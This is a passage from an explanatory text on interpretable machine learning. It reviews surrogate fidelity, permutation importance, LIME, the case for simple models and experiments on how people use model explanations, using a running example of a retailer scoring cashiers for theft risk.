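**Surrogate fidelity** is how closely a surrogate reproduces the deciding model's predictions, which is different from either model's accuracy. To measure it, an analyst runs both models on held-out records and calculates R² with the deciding model's output as the target. Yang and Borowczak don't report it. Based on the two models' errors on the test cashiers, the root-mean-square difference between the predictions of least squares and the radial-kernel model could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.2 points.

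Selbæk and Hammer applied this idea to explanation methods on 13 real datasets with four kinds of model. They turned each explanation into one curve per feature, added up the curves and compared the totals with the model's predictions for new records. The average R² was 0.80 for SHAP, 0.70 for partial dependence plots (which show the average prediction at each value of a feature) and 0.54 for LIME. When they shuffled the values along each curve, R² fell below zero for every method, so the test results depend on what the explanations contain.

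Rudin points out that if a surrogate agrees with the deciding model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%. Those errors may be concentrated among the unusual cashiers whom managers most need to understand, so the analyst should also report the agreement rate for cashiers above the review threshold.

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still use the wrong features. If the noise in schedule changes had a variance of 0.1 instead of 2, the surrogate's R² would be 0.95, and its list would still contain only the feature that the deciding model ignores. Leaving out columns that the deciding model never receives prevents only some of these mistakes, because a model can receive a column without using it.

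**Permutation importance** is the accuracy lost when a column's values are shuffled. It is measured on the model that makes the prediction, without refitting it. It works with any model and can detect interactions. In the refund example, shuffling the refund column changes half the cashiers' scores by 4 points, even though the column's linear coefficient is zero.

Permutation importance usually measures how much shuffling a feature's values changes a model's accuracy, so it can overlook features that the model uses but that don't help it predict. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained a tree model on 20 random features and a target unrelated to all of them. The model fitted accidental patterns in the training data. On test data, permutation importance rated every feature as irrelevant, since none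 helped to predict the target, but SHAP showed that the model was using them. To find out which features the model uses, an analyst can measure how much shuffling changes the predictions instead of their accuracy.

Shuffling also creates unrealistic records, such as a cashier with a huge number of items and hardly any sales value. The training data may contain nothing similar, so the model's output for such a record means little. Selbæk and Hammer's results suggest this is a particular problem for smooth models. With simulated features correlated at 0.85, adding up partial dependence curves reproduced tree models with an R² of about 0.9, but a radial-kernel support vector machine with only 0.62 and a neural network with 0.54. They think the smooth models gave distorted predictions for unrealistic combinations, but they did not test this directly. The best cashier model also had a radial kernel,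 so a retailer should be careful with this check. Shuffling item count and sales value together would avoid the worst combinations.

The simplest check for an individual score is to change one input and rerun the model that made the prediction. This shows exactly how that model's score changes, and the analyst doesn't need to know how the model works.

Changing one number at a time can miss reasons that overlap. Suppose a model flags anyone with more than 5 voids or more than $200 of refunds. For a cashier with 9 voids and $300 of refunds, correcting either number alone leaves the flag in place, so neither seems to matter. Changing the numbers in pairs would show that both do, but with 28 features that takes hundreds of runs. Rudin adds that the smallest change that would reverse a decision can differ from person to person, so the change a computer calculates as smallest may not be the smallest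 for the person concerned.

LIME fits a linear model to the deciding model's outputs for random variations of one record, giving the most weight to the variations closest to that record. This can recover effects that a single linear surrogate misses. In the shift-length example, the LIME coefficient for shift length would be positive for a cashier with long shifts and negative for one with short shifts, as long as the variations stayed close to the original record. For a cashier with an average shift length, the coefficient would be near zero, even though a large change in either direction would raise the score.

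The result depends on how far the variations spread, and LIME can also create unrealistic records. The low score of 0.54 in Selbæk and Hammer's test was also partly due to LIME's default ridge penalty, which shrinks the coefficients. When Selbæk and Hammer rescaled the curves to fit the model's predictions, the R² rose to 0.76. LIME's ranking may therefore be more trustworthy than the sizes of its effects.

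### Letting the simple model decide

Rudin argues that for important decisions, organisations should avoid the problem by using a model that people can understand. If an explanation reproduced the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) also recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions wherever possible.

Rudin's main example is a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

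How much accuracy you lose by using a simple model depends on the data and on what counts as simple. Selbæk and Hammer measured the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one on their yes-or-no prediction tasks. The average was 0.917 for the complex models, 0.900 for an *additive model*, which adds up one curve per feature, and 0.883 for a linear model. Many managers wouldn't notice the gap of 0.03 between the complex and linear models, though a lender might care about it.

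Linear models can lose much more accuracy when the target is a number than when it is a yes-or-no answer. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no targets, most methods performed about equally well. For numerical targets, linear models were among the worst, and an additive method called the explainable boosting machine ranked first. The study didn't include complex models, so it shows how much accuracy one can gain by switching from linear models to other interpretable ones, but not how far those would still fall short of complex models.

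*BAM* (Koike, 2026) reports an especially large gain in predicting bike rentals. A linear model had a typical error of 142, an explainable boosting machine with one curve per feature had 100, and a version that also included interactions between pairs of features had 49. On a diabetes dataset, moving through the same three models raised the ranking measure only from 0.825 to 0.831. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy when interactions among many features dominate but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly when datasets are small.

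These results support Rudin's position more strongly for additive models than for linear ones. But additive models are harder to summarise, because a manager would need to look at a curve for each feature. Koike argues that these curves and the pairwise maps are often too irregular for people to check against what they know. An additive model also doesn't fix a bad target or remove the influence of a deleted feature, though it makes both easier to investigate.

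Molnar and colleagues recommend starting with simple models and choosing a complex one only if the gain in accuracy is statistically significant and relevant. An additive model would be the obvious next step with 991 cashiers and a numerical target, but Yang and Borowczak didn't try one. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce complex models to report how accurate interpretable ones are, and a retailer could ask its software vendor to do the same.

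If the radial-kernel model were still more accurate, the retailer would have to decide whether the improvement justified giving up a model that managers could check for themselves. It does not seem to, because the model would only be better at predicting the consultants' scores, and nobody has shown that this would help the retailer catch more thieves.

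## How managers read and use the list

A model that managers can check for themselves is an advantage only if they do check it and notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model:

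price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

A second version had the same two coefficients plus six more, for features such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the coefficients, and others saw only the features the model used and the price it predicted. This gave four presentations, with two or eight features and visible or hidden coefficients. Everyone saw the same flats and all eight facts about each flat. With one exception, both versions predicted the same price after rounding, so the groups differed only in how the model looked.

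### What visible coefficients do

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats and then went through twelve new ones. For each new flat, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the real price. The last two flats each had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. Because the model adds $350,000 per bathroom, it priced the three-bathroom flat at about $1.5 million, although the flat had only 726 square feet. The two-feature model predicted $1.19 million for the two-bathroom flat, which had sold for $649,000.

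The second experiment repeated the first with 750 people and prices closer to the US average. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they saw the model. The fourth, with 800 people, used only the two-feature version and didn't ask participants to guess the model's prediction.

The table shows the differences between groups, measured in standard deviations and calculated from the published test statistics. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one. The last column covers only people who got no warning about the odd flats.

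| Outcome | Groups compared | Exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 | Exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the model's prediction | Two visible coefficients against the other three presentations | 0.88 better | 0.98 better | – | – |
| Following the model on ordinary flats | Two visible coefficients against eight hidden ones | 0.06, not significant | 0.06, not significant | 0.09, not significant | – |
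| Correcting the price of the three-bathroom flat | Visible against hidden coefficients | 0.19 worse | 0.34 worse | 0.01, not significant | 0.37 worse |

People who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing what it would predict. They didn't follow its predictions any more closely on ordinary flats, even though doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. In the first experiment, however, they rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale.

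On the three-bathroom flat, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price, which is the opposite of what one would hope for from a transparent model. The difference was about $37,000 in the first experiment and about $6,700 in the second, where it was less than 5% of a price of roughly $150,000. The results for the two-bathroom flat were less clear. Seeing the coefficients made no significant difference to how far people moved from the model's price, but the people who saw them made less accurate final estimates.

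Having a model mattered more than how it looked. On ordinary flats, people shown any version of the model did about one standard deviation better than a group without one, and would have done even better by copying its prediction. On the two-bathroom flat, the group without a model did best.

In the first two experiments, participants who saw eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's prediction, followed it least and estimated the real price least accurately. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the result was the same both times. They suspect that the coefficient for the number of rooms may have put people off. The model subtracted money for each additional room because the number of rooms is correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. A manager looking at 28 coefficients would probably see several that are similarly counterintuitive.

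Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that seeing the formula makes people worse at spotting a bad price because the extra numbers distract them from the flat itself. This would also explain the third experiment, where people had already looked at each flat and priced it before they saw the model. The effect remained in the fourth experiment, which didn't ask people to guess the model's prediction, so it doesn't seem to arise because they had just guessed the model's high figure correctly and let it influence their own estimate.

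Visible coefficients are still useful to someone with time to study them. The researchers found the model's weakness by reading the formula, and they designed the odd flats to exploit it. An analyst at a retailer could check the formula for weaknesses in the same way before any manager sees a score.

### Other kinds of explanation

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of decisions made with AI. About half of the studies gave people explanations, which did not significantly improve the decisions. Three recent experiments had mostly the same result.

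Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people accept or reject eight loan applications. Some had no AI, some had only its prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and the rest also got one of four explanations:

- the contribution of each feature
- three similar applications
- a rule
- three counterfactuals (altered applications that would have changed the prediction)

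The odds of a correct decision were about 1.4 times as high with feature contributions and 1.5 times as high with counterfactuals. Neither result met the strict threshold that Cau and Spano set because they were testing several hypotheses.

A later analysis of the same data was more favourable to counterfactuals. Its coefficients suggest that counterfactuals helped mainly when the AI was wrong, more than doubling the odds of a correct decision, and made little difference when the AI was right. Managers need that kind of help, but the analysis was exploratory, and participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature contributions.

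The study measured *need for cognition* (how much someone enjoys effortful thinking), which is a personality trait rather than the cognitive ability its title suggests. People with a higher need for cognition were no more accurate when they had explanations.

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (2026), Röber, Goedhart and colleagues also compared feature importance with counterfactuals. They asked 236 people on Mechanical Turk to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of a random forest. One group got no explanation, one got SHAP values, one got a single counterfactual, and one got a counterfactual with a range for each feature. For the day cashier with 7 voids, $40 of refunds and a score of 12.3, a single counterfactual would be "6 voids and $40 of refunds would give a score below 12". With ranges, it would be "5 to 6 voids and $20 to $40 of refunds would give a score below 12".

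Compared with no explanation, only the ranges made people's estimates significantly more accurate, by about 0.16 standard deviations. Estimates were also more accurate with the single counterfactual (0.12) and feature importance (0.10), but those differences could be due to chance. Röber and colleagues call the ranges clearly superior, but they found no significant differences between the three types of explanation, so that claim is too strong. None of the three types helped people predict the AI's output for a new house.

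In a later round, participants chose whether to estimate a price themselves or leave it to the AI. When they could see all the facts about the house, those who had seen ranges left it to the AI more often than those without explanations. This was sensible because people tended to make larger errors on their own, but it would be a bad choice with a worse model.

Explanations written by language models are easier to read than a list of contributions, so retailers may be tempted to use them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, now an old model, predicted whether students would pass a course and whether people earned above a threshold, and wrote explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each of 320 participants made 20 decisions, with one type of explanation or with the prediction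 alone.

Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. People with a neutral explanation followed the AI more often, by about 0.45 standard deviations, but their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. About 30% of participants who saw only the prediction or a neutral explanation did better than the AI, compared with 23% of those who read persuasive explanations, though this difference could be due to chance. A fluent paragraph about a cashier's voids could therefore make a manager more willing to accept the score but no better at judging it.

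Explanations do help in some tasks. Marusich and colleagues mention an experiment on mushroom picking in which they improved people's decisions.

Guo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect only limited benefit from explanations. An explanation is calculated from the features and the prediction, so it adds no information for someone who already has both and can help them only by making that information easier to use. Someone who already uses it perfectly gains nothing. A manager who gets a score without the 28 columns learns something from a list of reasons, but might learn as much from the cashier's record.

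They recommend asking first how much the available information could improve decisions at best, then how much of that improvement people already achieve without the explanation, and only then what the explanation adds. For example, if a retailer reviews every cashier above 12 anyway, the list can't improve the choice of whom to review and can only affect what the manager does during the review.

### From online participants to managers

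None of these experiments involved managers judging their own staff. A store manager knows the job, the store and the people, including details missing from the data, such as a faulty scanner at one till. Cau and Spano cite an earlier experiment in which feature contributions worked best for people who knew something about the subject, so a list may help managers more than it helps online participants.

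Managers also have more at stake, but that may not make them better at rejecting wrong advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 people diagnosed invented creatures from images, with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Half could lose a £4.50 bonus and read that the disease was life-threatening. The others could lose £1.50 and read that the disease was mild. The higher-stakes group took longer, followed wrong advice more often, and was no more accurate overall. The sample was small, and losing £4.50 is very different from wrongly accusing an employee of theft.

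Managers also get less feedback than people in the house-price experiments, who practised on cases where they learned the true price and so could find out how good the model was. A store manager rarely learns whether a cashier with a high score was stealing, which probably makes it harder to know when to distrust the model.

The closest evidence from a real workplace comes from Pannini and Benassi's study of British call centres. Many managers there seemed to have a limited understanding of how the scoring algorithms worked. In some centres, employees could ask a manager to review a badly scored call, while in others this was difficult. Feelings towards the software were less negative where managers could correct its mistakes. This finding is about whether people thought the process was fair, and doesn't show whether the managers' corrections were right.

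The exact effect sizes probably don't apply to managers. A crowded display might still affect them, because the effect seems to depend more on attention than on knowledge, and busy managers have little attention to spare.

### A plausible story for every feature

Experts who review a short list can find serious problems with a model, but they can also find an explanation for almost anything. The colon-cancer study by Guyon and colleagues contains an example of each.

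When Guyon and colleagues trained the model on 31 of the 62 tissue samples, the top gene on the list was associated with smooth muscle. Normal colon samples contain many muscle cells, while tumour samples consist mostly of epithelial cells, which line the colon. The model was therefore sorting samples by tissue type, which is not informative about cancer. The researchers could check this because each sample had a *muscle index*, a measure of its muscle content. Most of the samples the model misclassified were tumours with a high index or normal tissue with a low one, as you would expect if it was relying on muscle.

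With all 62 samples, the support vector machine's highest-ranked smooth-muscle gene was 41st, but RFE with a least-squares model still ranked one first. The least-squares list would have looked as good as any other to someone who didn't know what that gene did.

The second case concerns the seven genes that the support vector machine ranked highest on the full data. The fourth belonged to *Trypanosoma*, a parasite. Guyon and colleagues first suspected an error in the data or in their method. Then they found reports that patients infected with *Trypanosoma* develop resistance to colon cancer, and suggested that this might lead to a vaccine. They eventually found a plausible connection to cancer for all seven genes. These connections came from a literature search, which a medical doctor on the team reviewed, and they say that nobody had verified any of them by experiment.

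The muscle explanation is more convincing because it correctly predicted which samples the model would get wrong. The parasite explanation came after the ranking, and nobody tested it. The parasite gene may have a real connection with cancer, but an explanation found afterwards is weak evidence when there are thousands of published papers to search for one.

A retailer can apply the same standard. Suppose the number of voids ranks first on the list, and a manager attributes this to cashiers who supervise the self-checkouts and cancel items for customers all day. The analyst can check whether those cashiers have unusually high predicted scores but normal actual losses. If the manager says that many voids show a careless attitude, it is hard to think of a result that would count against that explanation.

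One could also test the managers by adding a few randomly chosen columns to the list without identifying them. If managers explain these as easily as the real ones, their explanations are not evidence that the list is right.

### Coaching staff on the listed features

Yang and Borowczak hoped managers would coach staff on the listed features, but this makes sense only if those features cause the predicted outcome. Tešić and Hahn's *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022) reports two experiments, with 364 participants in total, in which counterfactual explanations of an AI's predictions made people more likely to believe that the features were causes in the real world. The explanations were only about the predictions. Similarly, "With 6 voids the score would be below 12" is true of the formula, but a manager could take it as advice.

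Suppose a cashier pockets a customer's cash and then voids the item so that the till balances. The diagram shows how theft, voids and the score might be related, with arrows from causes to effects.

```
theft ──────────→ losses
  │
  ↓
fake voids ─────→ recorded voids ─────→ score
                        ↑
                honest corrections
```

Recorded voids help predict theft because theft causes some of them. But the diagram has no arrow from recorded voids to theft or losses, so a manager who persuades cashiers to void fewer items changes the score without affecting either.

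Take the day cashier with 7 voids and a score of 12.3. After coaching, the number of voids falls to 3 and the score to 10.3, well below the review threshold of 12. This could happen in several ways:

- An honest cashier scans more carefully. Customers benefit, but there was no theft to prevent.
- An honest cashier stops correcting mistakes, or asks a colleague to enter the voids. Customers pay for items they didn't buy, or the colleague's score goes up.
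- A dishonest cashier steals in a way that none of the columns record, such as not scanning a friend's shopping.
- A dishonest cashier replaces four fake voids of $20 each with $80 of fake refunds. This adds 1.6 points, for a score of 11.9. The store loses as much as before, but the cashier is no longer up for review.

In each case, the store would see a lower score and could conclude that the coaching had worked.

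Requiring a supervisor to approve every void is different from asking for fewer voids because it makes fake ones harder to enter. Some cashiers may then stop stealing because they can't hide it, which would add a causal arrow from the approval rule to theft. The retailer can't tell from the coefficient of 0.5 points per void how strong this effect would be, or whether it exists.

The retailer could find out by introducing the rule or the coaching in a random half of its stores and comparing their losses with those of the other half. It should measure losses by missing cash and stock, not by the risk score, because the score falls whenever voids fall.

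### Staff who know the list

Employees can also change their behaviour without coaching once they learn what affects their scores. Suppose honest cashiers average 3 voids and dishonest ones 7, but the dishonest ones hear about the list and keep to 3. Voids no longer distinguish the two groups, but the formula still adds half a point for each void. The cashiers it flags for voids are now mostly honest people who had a bad week or never heard about the list. The formula's accuracy on last year's records does not reflect this change.

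In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) allow for this in advance by modelling how hard it is for people to change each kind of behaviour. They then look for a decision rule that still works after people have adapted to it, even if they know the whole rule. In a large field experiment in Kenya, such rules did better than rules from standard methods.

For a retailer, this would generally mean relying less on features that are easy to fake. A cashier can easily avoid voids, but may find it harder to change how much cash is missing from the till while still stealing. So a feature that predicts theft very well in past records can still be a poor choice for a score that staff know about.

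Keeping the list secret would slow adaptation, but it would leave honest employees guessing about their scores, like the British call-centre workers. Secrecy may also conflict with the right to an explanation where one applies. The secret probably wouldn't last, since managers who coach people on voids reveal that voids count.

### Wording and displays that researchers have tested

The simplest addition tested is a warning about unusual cases. In the fourth flat-price experiment, half the participants saw a red message above the odd flats that read "This apartment has an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms" and asked them to take this into account. People who saw it moved further from the model's inflated prices, by 0.33 standard deviations for one flat and 0.35 for the other. For the first flat, the harm from visible coefficients disappeared. For the second, which was more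 unusual, about half of the harm remained, though this could be chance.

The researchers knew which flats were odd because they had created them. A retailer would need a method for finding unusual records, and that method would sometimes miss one or flag a normal one. If warnings appeared for most cashiers, managers would presumably start to ignore them.

Managers could also look at the case before they see the score. In the third experiment, where people gave their own estimates first, showing the coefficients did no measurable harm. The evidence is weaker than for the warning, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not randomly assign people within one experiment to estimate before or after seeing the score. They also suggest hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them, but did not test this.

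Tešić and Hahn tested a correction for the causal misreading. They told people that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causal relationships, and this weakened the effect of the explanations on people's causal beliefs. Adding such a sentence to every list takes little effort. But a manager can easily overlook a general disclaimer after reading the lists for ten cashiers, so it may be better to attach it to the feature concerned.

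A model's stated confidence strongly affects whether people follow its predictions. In the loan experiment, the odds that people followed the AI were 3.4 times as high when its stated confidence was high. Yet only two of the four high-confidence predictions in the main test were right, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones. People still made more correct decisions on the high-confidence loans, so showing the confidence level may have done no harm there. A retailer should check that a model's confident predictions are more accurate before showing managers its confidence.

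Displays also need testing on the people who will use them. Yang and Borowczak proposed plots that show each cashier as a point in two dimensions, so that managers could rank their employees without reading columns of numbers. They compared the plots by *silhouette score*, which is 1 for compact, well-separated clusters and about 0 for overlapping ones. Plots of the two features that RFE selected scored between 0.07 and 0.12. The best plot, which used a method called t-SNE to compress all 28 features into two dimensions, scored 0.15. All of these scores are low, and they don't measure whether managers make better decisions with the plots.

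For the day cashier, a display based on the better-supported ideas might read:

In this example, a cashier scores 12.3, compared with an average of 11.6. Scores of 12 or more are reviewed. The cashier's 7 voids, compared with an average of 3, add 2.0 points. Refunds of $40, compared with an average of $100, subtract 1.2 points, and working the day shift subtracts 0.1. The record is unusual because few cashiers combine this many voids with so few refunds. With 5 to 6 voids and $20 to $40 of refunds, the score would be below 12, but this describes how the score is calculated and does not mean that fewer voids would reduce theft.

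The manager would first see the cashier's record and write down whether anything in it needs explaining, then open the display. Nobody has tested this combination, and the parts could interfere with each other because the range of voids might prompt the coaching that the last sentence is meant to discourage. A retailer worried about that could leave the range out of the manager's version and give it only to cashiers who ask how the score works.
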